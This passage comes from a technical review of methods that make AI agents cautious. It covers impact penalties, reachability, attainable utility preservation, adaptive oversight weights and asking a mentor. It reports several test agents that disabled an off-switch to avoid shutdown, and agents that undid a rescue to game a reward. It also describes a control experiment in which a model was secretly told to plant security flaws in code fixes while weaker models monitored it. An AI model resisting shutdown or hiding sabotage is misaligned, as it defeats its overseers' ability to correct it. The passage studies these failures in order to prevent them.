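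An engineer would have to convert some reversibility estimates to probabilities before using them in this formula. For example, the score from Grinsztajn and colleagues is about 0.5 for an action that the agent undoes freely.

The estimate of harm has to come from another source. Eysenbach and colleagues admit that their method treats all hard resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. They suggest giving each kind of reset its own penalty, but didn't test this. An engineer can set such penalties for harms on a list. The reversibility estimate is still useful for actions that nobody has rated, because people have time to notice and correct an unexpected harm if they can undo it. The engineer could assume that every unrated action would do substantial harm if it couldn't be undone, and lower that estimate once a person has approved that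 kind of action. Sending a finished report would then carry a penalty only until a person had approved sending such reports. An unfamiliar action that the agent can easily undo would carry little penalty from the start.

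## Do impact penalties make agents careful or merely inactive?

A reversibility estimate gives the same score to breaking a cup and burning down a warehouse, because nobody can undo either. An *impact penalty* distinguishes them by how much an action changes what the agent can do afterwards, compared with a baseline such as doing nothing. Engineers don't have to list the harms in advance, but an agent can avoid nearly all impact by staying idle. The penalty is therefore useful only if some weight on it makes the agent choose a gentler way of doing its task, and only a much larger weight makes it give up.

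### A baseline and a measure of deviation

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, break an impact penalty into two parts. The *baseline* is a state s′ to compare with the current state s. The *deviation measure* d is a number for how much s differs from s′. The reward becomes

r′ = r − λ × d(s; s′)

Impact penalties can measure an agent's effects against three baselines. The *starting state* is the world as the agent found it. The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its last action.

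The simplest deviation measures use *reachability*. If the fastest way from state x to state y takes N steps, the reachability R(x; y) is γᴺ, and if there is no way at all, it is zero. With γ = 1, R is 1 for every state the agent can get to and 0 for the rest. *Unreachability* is 1 − R(s; s′), so it is high when the agent can't get back to the baseline. *Relative reachability* takes every possible state x into account:

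d(s; s′) = average over all x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

This is the average loss of access. Easier access to one state doesn't make up for losing another.

Some effects take time. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it falls off the end, the stepwise baseline contains a broken vase too, so the agent would never incur a penalty. *Stepwise relative reachability* therefore replaces R(s; x) with an average over the future in which the agent does nothing more:

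RV(s; x) = (1 − γ) × [R(s; x) + γR(s₁; x) + γ²R(s₂; x) + …]

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow s if the agent stays idle. The program computes these states from both the current state and the baseline. The vase breaks in only one of these two futures, so the agent incurs the penalty when it puts the vase on the belt.

### A box in the way

One of Krakovna and colleagues' test worlds has a box between the agent and its goal. The agent can push the box but not pull it. In this small version, A is the agent, B the box and G the goal:

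```
■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■
■ · A ■ ■ ■
■ · B · · ■
■ ■ · · · ■
■ ■ ■ · G ■
■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■
```

The agent can push the box straight down and reach the goal in 5 moves, but this leaves the box stuck in a corner. It can also walk round to the left of the box and push it right, which takes 7 moves and leaves the box movable. Both pushes are irreversible. After pushing the box right, the agent can push it back from the other side, but it then stands on the wrong side of the box and can't return to where it started.

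From the start, 60 arrangements of agent and box are possible. With γ = 1, and with the experiment's rewards of 50 for the goal and −1 per move, the two paths compare as follows:

| | Push down | Push right |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 45 | 43 |
| Arrangements still reachable | 10 of 60 | 47 of 60 |
| Unreachability | 1 | 1 |
| Relative reachability penalty | 0.83 | 0.22 |

Suppose the penalty applies once, at the push, and standing still incurs none. With relative reachability, the agent takes the longer path once λ exceeds about 3.2 and stands still only when λ exceeds about 198. With unreachability, both paths have the same penalty, so no λ makes the agent take the longer, more careful path. It traps the box at any λ below 45 and stands still at any λ above 45.

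Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of baseline and deviation measure, with 20 training runs for each. In the box world, agents with relative reachability scored close to the maximum whatever the baseline, and agents with unreachability always trapped the box. However, the researchers chose each λ by trying eight values and keeping the one with the best score, and the score counted the side effect. An engineer who doesn't know which side effects matter couldn't choose λ that way.

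### Three faults and their remedies

A badly designed impact penalty can make an agent cause trouble it would otherwise have avoided. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a diner, who eats it. Eating the dish is irreversible, so agents given a relative reachability penalty with the starting state as its baseline took the dish off the belt to prevent this. On the loading dock, a robot with this penalty might block a lorry to stop it from leaving with its cargo. Agents with an inaction baseline left the sushi alone, because the diner would have eaten it even if they had done nothing.

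The inaction baseline has a different fault. In another test, the agent earned 50 points for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the baseline counted every step with an intact vase as a deviation. Many agents rescued the vase, collected the points and then put the vase back on the belt to break. The stepwise baseline penalizes the rescue only once, when the agent earns the reward, so the agent gains nothing by undoing the rescue.

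The box world shows the flaw in the unreachability penalty. After one irreversible step, the agent has no reason to avoid more, which Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, calls the "what the hell effect". For example, a cooking robot has to break eggs to make an omelette, after which it incurs no further penalty for setting the kitchen on fire.

| Fault | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing other people's changes | starting state as baseline | inaction baseline |
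| Undoing its own good work | inaction baseline | stepwise inaction baseline |
| Ceasing to care after one irreversible step | unreachability | relative reachability or AUP |

### Keeping other goals within reach

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachability with the ability to earn other rewards. Their method is *attainable utility preservation*, or AUP. The designer supplies a set of extra reward functions, which can be random and need have nothing to do with the task. The agent learns a Q-value Qᵢ for each one. Its reward for an action a is then

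R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| ÷ ΣQᵢ(s, nothing)

Suppose there are three extra goals, worth 10, 6 and 4 to the dock robot if it does nothing. After it shoves a pallet into a corner, they are worth 10, 1 and 5. The absolute changes add up to 6, and dividing by the original total of 20 and multiplying by λ gives a penalty of 0.3λ.

The random goals work because damage tends to affect many goals at once. Breaking a vase, for instance, interferes with every goal that involves it. In the box world, five random reward functions were enough.

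The formula counts gains as well as losses so that the agent doesn't resist correction. If an agent is about to be switched off, doing nothing would leave it unable to pursue any goal, so disabling the switch would increase every Q-value. A penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage this. In a test with an off switch, agents that planned ahead with AUP accepted the shutdown, while those penalised only for losses disabled the switch. Krakovna and colleagues found a similar pattern, but they warn that penalising gains also makes it harder for an agent to make changes that people want.

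AUP did well in all five of Turner and colleagues' small test worlds, while relative reachability with an inaction baseline failed in two. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass all five if it uses AUP's baseline and penalizes gains as well as losses, so the comparison mainly supports those two design choices. The successful AUP agents had a perfect model of the world. A version that learned without a model disabled its off-switch because it compared actions only one step ahead.

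The formula also shows one way AUP makes agents inactive. The run ends when the agent reaches its goal, so it can no longer pursue any extra goal and all the Q-values fall to zero. The changes then add up to the whole original total, making the penalty exactly λ. The goal earns 1 point, so finishing earns a net 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes, however harmless its route. Turner and colleagues used a λ of 0.67 by default, and suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent does its task.

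### When doing nothing is dangerous

Near irreversible harm, doing nothing can be the most harmful choice. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent is driving a car on a winding road, and the car will crash if the agent stops steering. A penalty that measures damage relative to doing nothing would therefore not penalize the agent for spilling coffee in the car.

The dock robot has the same problem if it is rolling towards the edge and has to brake now. If "nothing" means letting it roll, the baseline is a fall, after which it can do very little. Relative reachability then does not penalise the robot for knocking a parcel off the dock as it rolls. AUP gives braking a large penalty, because braking preserves the robot's ability to achieve goals that it would otherwise have lost. Engineers could avoid both results by making the baseline action full braking, which some safety filters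 use as a backup manoeuvre.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, found another gap in the stepwise baseline. Suppose an agent leaves a house to go to a shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent incurs a penalty when it opens the door, because the program predicts the broken vase. But the penalty is the same whether or not the agent then closes the door, because leaving it open counts as doing nothing and adds no penalty.

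If the inaction baseline starts at the beginning of the run, the vase is intact in that baseline, so the agent has a reason to close the door. They therefore recommend this baseline, although it also made agents put the rescued vase back on the belt. Both actions bring the world closer to what it would have been without the agent, and an impact penalty alone doesn't show which one is an improvement.

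Relative reachability with γ = 1 avoids the problem in the vase test. The agent could put the vase back at any time, so it incurs no penalty for rescuing it. But it also incurs no penalty for anything else it could undo, such as parking in front of a fire exit.

### A bonus for future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues' own method gives the agent a bonus for being able to do other tasks later. Each possible future task i consists of reaching some state, and its value Vᵢ is γᴺ if that state is N steps away. The bonus in state s is

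β × D × average over all i of Vᵢ(s)

where β is the weight of the bonus, and D is 1 at the end of the run and 1 − γ before that. A broken vase lowers the bonus because the agent can no longer do any task that needs the vase.

On its own, this bonus would also lead the agent to stop the diner from eating the sushi, since some future task might need it. The researchers therefore replace Vᵢ(s) with the smaller of Vᵢ(s) and Vᵢ(s′), where s′ is the inaction baseline. If the diner would have eaten the sushi in that baseline, tasks that need it add nothing to the bonus, whatever the agent does. The researchers prove that this version never gives the agent a reason to interfere in worlds without chance. In such worlds, it also creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

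They tested the method in small grid worlds, including one where the agent had to collect coins from among boxes. The coins vanish when the agent takes them, so the task can't be done reversibly. This table gives the average number of unwanted actions per run:

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | 2 coins | 3 coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
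| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Rewarding the agent for being able to return to the start was useless whenever the task required an irreversible step. The exact version of the future-task method ran out of memory with three coins, and the neural network that approximates it was less reliable.

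Krakovna and colleagues set the weight β as high as they could while the agent still earned the full task reward, or at least 90% of it with the neural network. An engineer can follow this rule without knowing which side effects to look for. But the rule excludes every weight that makes the agent give up, so we can't tell from the results how easily the method leads to inactivity.

### AUP in a larger world

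*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. An agent moves around the grid and earns points for creating or removing certain cells. It can disrupt a green pattern just by walking past, but green cells don't affect the reward. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of a run with how they would have developed without the agent. Wainwright and Eckersley thought that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before they could work in worlds this large.

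Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, adapted AUP to SafeLife by using a single extra reward function. A neural network learned from random play to compress a picture of the grid into one number, and that number became the extra reward. This table compares AUP agents with agents that used the same learning method and no penalty:

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
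|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | higher | 28% as many |
| Remove cells | about the same | about 75% as many |
| Create cells, many green patterns | lower | 63% as many |
| Create cells, with others appearing at random | 111% | 39% as many |

In three of the four tasks, these agents earned at least as much reward as agents without a penalty and caused less damage, so they were not merely inactive. A cruder penalty, which applied to every difference from the starting grid, often reduced side effects further but also reduced the reward. When new cells appeared at random, agents with this cruder penalty usually earned no reward and wandered erratically.

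AUP penalises a change less the more easily the agent can undo it. If the agent can get from one state to another and back in at most k steps each way, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the value of any goal differs between the two states by at most

(1 − γᵏ) ÷ (1 − γ)

With the γ of 0.97 used in SafeLife, this value is 1 for a change that takes one step to undo, 8.8 for one that takes ten, and at most 33. The agent can therefore push a crate aside and put it back later with little penalty, while the cruder method treats a moved crate like any other change.

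The results depend on λ, the weight of the penalty. Turner and colleagues raised it gradually from 0.001 to 0.1 during training. In tests on the easiest task, a final value of 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. They also warn that if λ is too large, the agent has no time to adapt and chooses inaction to escape the penalty. The main tests used the same grids as the training. Side effects tended to increase when the agents trained on a greater variety of grids, but were still lower than without AUP.

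### Safety only after the agent gives up

Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports less encouraging results from SafeLife, where agents were trained on three tasks with a range of penalty weights.

In the pattern-removal task, small penalty weights (λ) had little effect on either reward or side effects. Above a λ of about 0.35, reward dropped quickly, and side effects fell to nearly zero only after that. No intermediate weight was useful, and some made both reward and safety worse than lower weights did.

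This resembles the agent with the unreachability penalty in the box world, which kept trapping the box as the weight increased, until it stopped doing the task. If an agent hasn't found a safer way to do its task, every way it knows carries about the same penalty, so a larger λ only brings it closer to the point where the task is no longer worthwhile. That could explain the sudden drop, although the sweep didn't test it.

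In the task of creating patterns, the agents could get a moderately high reward or few side effects, but not both. Weights & Biases combined the results into one score:

75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length ÷ 1,000) − 200 × side effects

Every trained agent scored below zero, which is the score an agent gets for doing nothing for 1,000 steps. The score depends heavily on how much weight side effects get. For example, an agent that takes 500 steps to earn a reward of 1 scores below zero if its side-effect score is above 0.44.

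In the third task, the agent had to reach an exit by going through either fragile green patterns or sturdy yellow ones, which soon grow back. This task did have a safer route, but the agents didn't reliably learn to take it at any penalty weight. Larger penalties reduced the damage but left much of it. A penalty can make the safe route score best, but the agent still has to learn to tell the two kinds of pattern apart.

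### Did any of the agents slow down?

Of these experiments, only Turner and colleagues' SafeLife study comes close to reporting both pace and side effects, because it also records how many steps each run took. In the task with many green patterns, runs lasted about 780 steps with AUP and 472 without a penalty. When cells appeared at random, runs with AUP were a third shorter than those without a penalty.

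The number of steps is a poor measure of pace. Agents in SafeLife move one square at a time, so they can't choose a lower speed. A longer run might mean that the agent waited, took a detour or had trouble finishing. In the task where AUP runs were longer, the agents also earned less, so at least some of the extra steps may reflect failure instead of care. An agent that slowed down could also lose points on the Weights & Biases score, which deducts up to 25 for long runs.

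The formulas give little reason to expect agents to slow down. Suppose the dock robot has an accurate model and uses full braking as its baseline. While it can still stop before the edge, it can reach almost every place it could reach before, so its penalty is close to zero. If it accelerates past the point where it can stop, it loses access to nearly everything at once. The penalty therefore applies to the right action, but it doesn't make the robot slow down early enough to leave a margin for error. If the robot is unsure how well its brakes work, its expected access falls more gradually as it speeds up, so it has a reason to slow down sooner.

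AUP can also penalise movement itself if the discount factor, γ, is too low. Turner and colleagues found that the value of the extra goals then depends mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings, so every step changes it. A penalty on each step favours short routes and standing still, even where there is no danger.

### Letting losses set the penalty weight

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adjusts λ while the agent works, because the right value is hard to find in advance. Its method, *Calibrated Collective Oversight*, also extends AUP to language-model agents. Q-values are hard to compute for these agents, so the method instead uses scores from any set of evaluators, such as smaller language models.

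At each step, the main agent proposes several actions and gives each a score U(a) for how useful it is. One of the options is a cautious baseline action a₀, such as deferring to a person. Each evaluator i gives every action a score qᵢ(a). The program then chooses the action with the highest value of

U(a) − λ × Σ|qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

Afterwards it observes a loss between 0 and 1, where 0 means no harm, and updates the weight:

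new λ = old λ + η × (loss − target)

This rule is almost the same as the one the Lagrangian method uses during training, but it runs while the agent is in use. The target is the average loss the engineer will accept.

Overman and Bayati prove that after T actions, the average loss is at most

target + ((λ_max − λ_start) ÷ η + 1) ÷ T

where λ_max is a weight at which the agent always chooses the baseline action. The bound holds even if an adversary picks the situations. It assumes that the baseline action never causes a loss, that every other action gets some penalty, and that the program sees each loss immediately. If reports of losses arrive up to D steps late, the bound grows by only D ÷ T.

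### Why an average is weak protection

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a safe baseline action and a harmful one that scores 3 points higher on usefulness but has a penalty of λ. λ starts at zero, with η = 0.3 and a target of 5%. Each harmful action raises λ by 0.285, so the agent causes 11 losses in a row before λ passes 3. It then chooses the baseline, and each safe action lowers λ by 0.015. After ten safe actions, λ is below 3 again and the agent causes another loss. From then on, it causes one loss every 20 actions.

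The average approaches 5%, as guaranteed. But as with the Lagrangian method, λ rises only after harm has happened, which is too late if a single loss is irreversible. The rule also makes the agent less careful after every safe step, so a long period without accidents leaves it more willing to take risks.

Setting the target to zero would stop λ from ever falling, but the agent in this example would still cause ten losses first. A larger η would reduce that to one. To prevent even the first loss, λ has to start high enough. Overman and Bayati show that it is high enough if it is at least

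(largest gain in usefulness over the baseline) ÷ (smallest evaluator penalty on a harmful action)

In the example, this is 3 ÷ 1, or 3. An engineer would rarely know the smallest penalty in advance, because it depends on the harmful action that the evaluators are worst at spotting. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and see it as a complement to monitoring individual actions for such catastrophes.

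### Tests with language-model agents

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software issues from *SWE-bench*, a set of programming tasks. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote three fixes for each issue, each with a different amount of effort. About half the time, it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough fix. The quickest fix was the baseline. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated each fix after seeing it and four random files from the project.

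| Setting | Fixes with a planted flaw | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the quickest fix | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of flawed fixes followed the target closely, even when the researchers raised the chance of a planted flaw from 20% to 80% partway through. After that increase, 6.1% of fixes had a flaw against a target of 5%, compared with 18.2% when the evaluators instead voted on each fix and the program adjusted the acceptance threshold.

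The gain in usefulness was small, however. With a target of 5%, the program solved 7 more issues than by always choosing the quickest fix, and it let through 15 planted flaws. The test also made the task easier by telling the program immediately whether each chosen fix was flawed. In practice, a hidden flaw may stay undiscovered until someone exploits it.

The second test used *MACHIAVELLI*, a set of text adventure games in which players can often gain by lying or hurting others. A model rated the ethical violations of each possible action, and the baseline was the action with the fewest. Over ten runs of one game, the results were:

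| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 |

At the 15% target, the agent committed far fewer violations than without oversight and earned about the same reward, so it hadn't simply become passive. At 5%, it lost about a quarter of its reward.

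An earlier version of the software test measures inactivity more directly, because its baseline was to defer instead of submitting a fix. The agent deferred on 66% of the issues with a target of 5%, and on 21% with a target of 20%. Only 30% of the most thorough fixes had a planted flaw, and every issue came with two other fixes that never did, so with perfect evaluators the agent would never have needed to defer.

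One likely reason is the absolute value the method takes from AUP. If the evaluators rate deferring 6, a clean fix rated 9 gets the same penalty as a suspicious one rated 3. AUP penalizes gains as well as losses to stop an agent from protecting itself against shutdown. When the evaluators already rate how safe an action looks, an engineer could penalize only scores below the baseline's, so that the agent incurs no penalty for a fix the evaluators trust.

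## When should an agent wait or ask instead of moving slowly?

Slowing down helps only if something useful happens in the extra time. When the dock robot halves its speed, its sensors have longer to detect the edge and it can stop in a quarter of the distance. But a shopping agent that takes ten minutes to place a mistaken order does as much damage as one that takes a second, unless someone finds the mistake in those ten minutes. Such an agent needs information, which it can get by waiting or asking.

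### What waiting is worth

Suppose the order is right with probability 0.9 and then gains 10. Otherwise it is wrong and loses 60. Placing it now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3. If the agent can wait at a cost of 1 and learn the truth, it will place the order only if it is right, which is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8. The picture changes if the agent can fully undo a wrong order for 2:

| | A wrong order loses 60 | The agent can undo a wrong order for 2 |
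|---|---|---|
| Act now | 3 | 8.8 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then act | 2 | 7.8 |
| Wait and learn the truth | 8 | 8 |

In the second column, waiting is a mistake. In general, waiting to learn the truth is better than acting now if the delay reduces the payoff by less than the probability of harm times the loss. That product is 6 for the irreversible order and 0.2 for the reversible one. The gain of 10 doesn't affect this comparison, so an agent has no more reason to hurry with a more valuable order, provided the order keeps its value during the delay.

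Economists developed this argument for decisions such as building on wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that planners who ignore what they may learn later are too ready to build. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result and called it the "irreversibility effect". The OECD lists three conditions for it: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* points out that uncertainty doesn't affect the timing of a decision that investors can reverse freely.

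Arrow and Fisher called the value that these planners overlook the *quasi-option value*. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe it as a tax on acting now that corrects the planner's decision. An agent that expects to learn nothing values acting at 3 and waiting at 2, so it acts. Information would raise the value of waiting to 8, so the tax is 6, which lowers the score for acting to −3 and makes the agent wait. When the agent can undo the order, the tax is only 0.2 and the agent still acts. A fixed tax of 6 would make it wait in both cases.

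The quasi-option value is therefore a caution penalty of exactly the right size. However, Fisher and Hanemann agree with one of their critics that nobody can estimate it separately, because it is a result of fully analysing the decision. An engineer who has done that analysis already knows what the agent should do. The penalty is still useful if the engineer can analyse typical cases in advance but the agent can't do so while it is working.

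Imperfect information can be worth waiting for. If a check reduces the agent's payoff by 1 and never stops a good order, it is worthwhile when it catches more than one wrong order in six. But false alarms can cancel the benefit. If the check catches 80% of wrong orders but also stops half of the good ones, waiting is worth only 2.3, which is less than acting now, so the agent should act now.

### When only acting brings information

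Sometimes an agent can learn nothing by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where companies have to drill exploratory wells to find out how much there is. In such cases, the prospect of learning strengthens the argument for acting now. They think most decisions about wild land are different, because scientists can study its plants without anyone building on it.

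If an agent can learn only by acting, it should take small steps. Suppose it has to email 1,000 customers, with the same odds and stakes as the order. It could email 50 of them first and see how they react. If gains and losses are proportional to the number of emails, a bad message loses 3 instead of 60. The plan is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 3 = 8.7, or 7.7 if the trial causes a delay that reduces the value by 1.

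Moving slowly works only if a small step does less harm and still reveals the problem. The dock robot can test its brakes on a wet floor at low speed, far from the edge, but it can't learn anything useful by driving partway off the dock.

### Where the economists' argument can fail

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, found that people who expect more information keep more options open when the choice is all or nothing, like the order. The same holds in a model where a planner decides how much farmland to turn into highway.

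In a model of saving, people who expect to learn more about their investments may save either more or less, depending on their preferences. Spending is irreversible in that it leaves less money for later, so they have a reason to save so that they can use the information. But the information also makes them better off in the future, which is a reason to spend more now. They save more if a standard measure of risk aversion is below 1, less if it is above 1, and the same amount if it is exactly 1.

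For example, suppose someone has to spread their wealth over three periods, and whatever they invest in the second is equally likely to quadruple or shrink to a quarter. Their savings earn no interest before then, and they don't discount the future. With a risk aversion of 0.5, they spend 28.1% of their wealth in the first period if they don't expect to learn the return before they invest, and 26.2% if they do. With a risk aversion of 2, expecting to learn the return raises their first-period spending from 28.9% to 29.7%.

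Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied a product that may turn out to be harmful. They concluded that expected scientific progress justifies cutting consumption earlier only if people's *prudence*, the strength of their motive to save against uncertainty, is more than twice their risk aversion. With the preferences in Epstein's savings model, this again means risk aversion below 1.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, defend the original argument. They show that some conditions other economists had thought necessary for the effect are only sufficient, and argue that the remaining exceptions are rather special and probably unimportant in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* also finds that the effect holds widely, but not when people are reluctant to shift consumption between periods.

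For AI agents, the argument is reliable when the choice is whether to take a single irreversible action. It is less reliable for resources that an agent uses up gradually, such as battery charge or a budget. A designer can't assume that an agent should use less of them now just because it expects better information.

### Asking a mentor

Often a person already knows whether an action would ruin everything. Asking that person can let the agent avoid what Plaut and colleagues call the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which the agent can find out only by taking the action.

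In the model from *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, the agent faces a new situation at every step and either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates the right action. Each action has some probability μ of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The probability of surviving all T steps is the product

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

The agent never observes these probabilities. Its goal is to bring its chance of survival as close as possible to the mentor's.

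To learn from the mentor, the agent has to reuse the mentor's actions in other situations. The researchers assume that reusing an action in a situation a distance D from the original adds at most L × D to the risk. If L is 0.5 and D is 0.01, the added risk is at most half a percentage point.

Even with this assumption, it can be fatal for an agent to ask for help only rarely. The researchers prove this by dividing the possible situations into many sections and choosing the safe action in each independently, so an answer in one section doesn't help in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps, two possible actions and L = 1. A wrong guess adds at most 0.005% to the risk, and half that on average. But an agent that has to guess everywhere is wrong about 500,000 times, and its chance of survival is about 1 in 270,000, while the mentor is certain to survive.

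The agent can do much better if the mentor's behaviour follows a rule from a known family that is simple enough to learn. The algorithm then has two parts:

1. It gives every candidate rule a weight and usually picks a rule at random in proportion to the weights. Now and then it asks the mentor anyway, and lowers the weight of each rule that would have chosen differently.
2. Before acting on the chosen rule, it looks for the most similar past situation in which the mentor took the same action. If even that one is too different, it asks.

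The first part limits how often the agent is wrong, and the second limits how much risk each mistake adds. Together they bring the expected gap in survival to zero as T grows, and the share of steps with a question also goes to zero. But the guaranteed rates are slow when it takes many numbers to describe a situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they are:

| Numbers per situation | Gap in survival | Share of steps with a question | Steps needed to halve that share |
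|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(−1/3) | T^(−1/6) | 64 times as many |
| 3 | T^(−1/7) | T^(−1/14) | 16,384 times as many |
| 10 | T^(−1/21) | T^(−1/42) | 4.4 trillion times as many |

These are worst-case bounds, and a real agent might need to ask far fewer questions. Still, the theorem gives engineers little reason to expect that a robot with a camera will soon stop asking them.

Plaut and colleagues later proved that any algorithm with this general survival guarantee also earns nearly as much reward per step as its mentor.

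### What the guarantee takes for granted

The guarantee depends on how safe the mentor is, so if the mentor would eventually drive off the dock, the agent may too. The researchers suggest that if nobody can find a mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to use an agent for that job.

The mentor also has to answer before the agent acts. If a worker takes 30 seconds to reply, a robot moving at 5 metres per second travels 150 metres while it waits, so it has to stop before it asks. Slowing down helps the robot ask because it can then stop in time. The robots in PAINT, by contrast, ask for help once they are stuck.

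The assumption about similarity is harder to check. The agent needs a measure of distance under which nearby situations call for similar actions. A dry floor and a wet one may look almost the same to a camera but have very different safe speeds. The robot would then treat the wet floor as familiar and not ask, much as Mohammedalamen and colleagues' agents confidently read the letter *o* as a digit.

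### A pessimistic agent

The idealised agent in Cohen and Hutter (2020) keeps many possible models of the world and weights each by how well it fits the evidence. It sets aside the least likely models and judges each plan by whichever remaining model predicts the worst result for it. When its prospects look poor by that standard, it can defer to a mentor.

In the ordering example, this agent scores acting now at −60 as long as it treats a wrong order as a real possibility, so it defers. Once the evidence makes a wrong order unlikely enough, it ignores that possibility and acts. The best cut-off for ignoring it depends on the stakes. If asking lowers the score by 1 and a mistake lowers it by 60, asking is worthwhile only while the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 60. A lower cut-off leads to needless questions, and a higher one makes the agent act when it should ask.

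This approach doesn't need a measure of distance between situations. However, as *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* explains, the agent needs a set of models that includes the true one, or something close to it, and updating the weights can take too much computation in a complex world. Plaut and colleagues also point out a weakness in reward guarantees like Cohen and Hutter's, which compare the agent with the mentor only from the agent's current situation onwards. An agent already in "Hell" therefore counts as successful, because nothing it does there makes any difference.

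### When delay does the harm

Waiting can also destroy what the agent is trying to protect. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* warns that delay often gradually reduces an action's benefits and sometimes removes the only chance to act. In the ordering example, learning the truth is worth at most 6. If each minute of delay loses 2 and a person needs five minutes to reply, asking loses 10, so the agent should place the order immediately.

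Di Gioia (2026), in *Cognitive Friction*, simulates an emergency in which an agent has to work out which of five deadly conditions a patient has. The agent can order a blood test, which takes 5 time steps, or an MRI scan, which takes 45 and reveals more. The patient's condition starts at 100 and worsens by about 0.5% per step. Di Gioia's agent gives each test the score

expected reduction in uncertainty − α × (cost of hospital load + cost of delay)

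and stops testing when no test scores above zero. The factor α sets how heavily the costs count. Di Gioia compared this agent with three that always chose the scan, with 200 simulated patients for each:

| Method | Average time | Patient's condition |
|---|---|---|
| Always scan, with no charge for delay | 114.5 | 56.8 |
| Always scan, stop once fairly certain | 102.6 | 60.2 |
| Always scan, exactly three times | 135.0 | 50.9 |
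| Charge for load and delay | 14.5 | 93.0 |

Raising α from its lowest to its highest setting cut the average time from 44.3 steps to 11.5 and improved the patient's condition from 80.3 to 94.4. Di Gioia's agent did better than the others mostly because it chose the quick test; stopping earlier explains little of the difference. The second agent stopped at about the same level of certainty but did badly because it used the slow scan.

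The simulation leaves out the danger of acting too soon. It was designed so that every agent diagnosed every patient correctly, which meant that a patient's condition depended only on the time taken. The quick agent was about 96% sure when it stopped, and the alternative that thought longest would have been surer. But even if 4% of the quick agent's patients had died from the wrong treatment, its average score would still have been about 90. More testing could have been better with a slower disease or a more dangerous treatment.

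Di Gioia also tested the rule on a language model, GPT-4.1, with 60 questions about an invented world. A right answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and looking up documents subtracted 1. Always looking them up averaged 5.33 points per question, while Di Gioia's rule averaged 2.20. The model had none of the answers in advance, but under the rule it answered 37% of the questions without looking up the documents. The rule measured uncertainty by how much five of the model's answers to the same question differed, so a model that repeated the same wrong answer was treated as certain.

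The rule also weighs the cost of looking something up against how much uncertainty that removes, but ignores how bad a mistake would be. In the ordering example, learning the truth removes the same amount of uncertainty whether a wrong order loses 60 or the agent can undo it for 2. The rule would therefore treat the two cases alike, although the agent should wait in the first and act in the second.

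### What a penalty would need to know

Suppose the answer to a question would stop a harmful action with probability q and wrongly stop a good one with probability f. Asking is better than acting now if

q × p × L > c × τ + f × (1 − p) × G

Here p is the chance of harm and L is the loss, which is small if the agent can easily undo the action. G is the gain from a good action, c is the value lost per second of delay, and τ is the number of seconds until the answer comes.

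A danger signal usually estimates only p, or p × L if engineers have matched it to real losses. A penalty based on that signal alone can't distinguish an order that can wait an hour from a patient who needs help within a minute. Making that distinction also requires c, the cost of delay, and τ, the time people take to reply. Engineers can measure τ, but someone who understands the task has to set c. The penalty also needs some estimate of q, because asking a person who knows no more than the agent doesn't help, however dangerous the action is.

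The harm from delay can also change from one moment to the next. A robot parked on the dock can wait for an answer with little harm, but a robot in the middle of a road should get to the other side before it asks.

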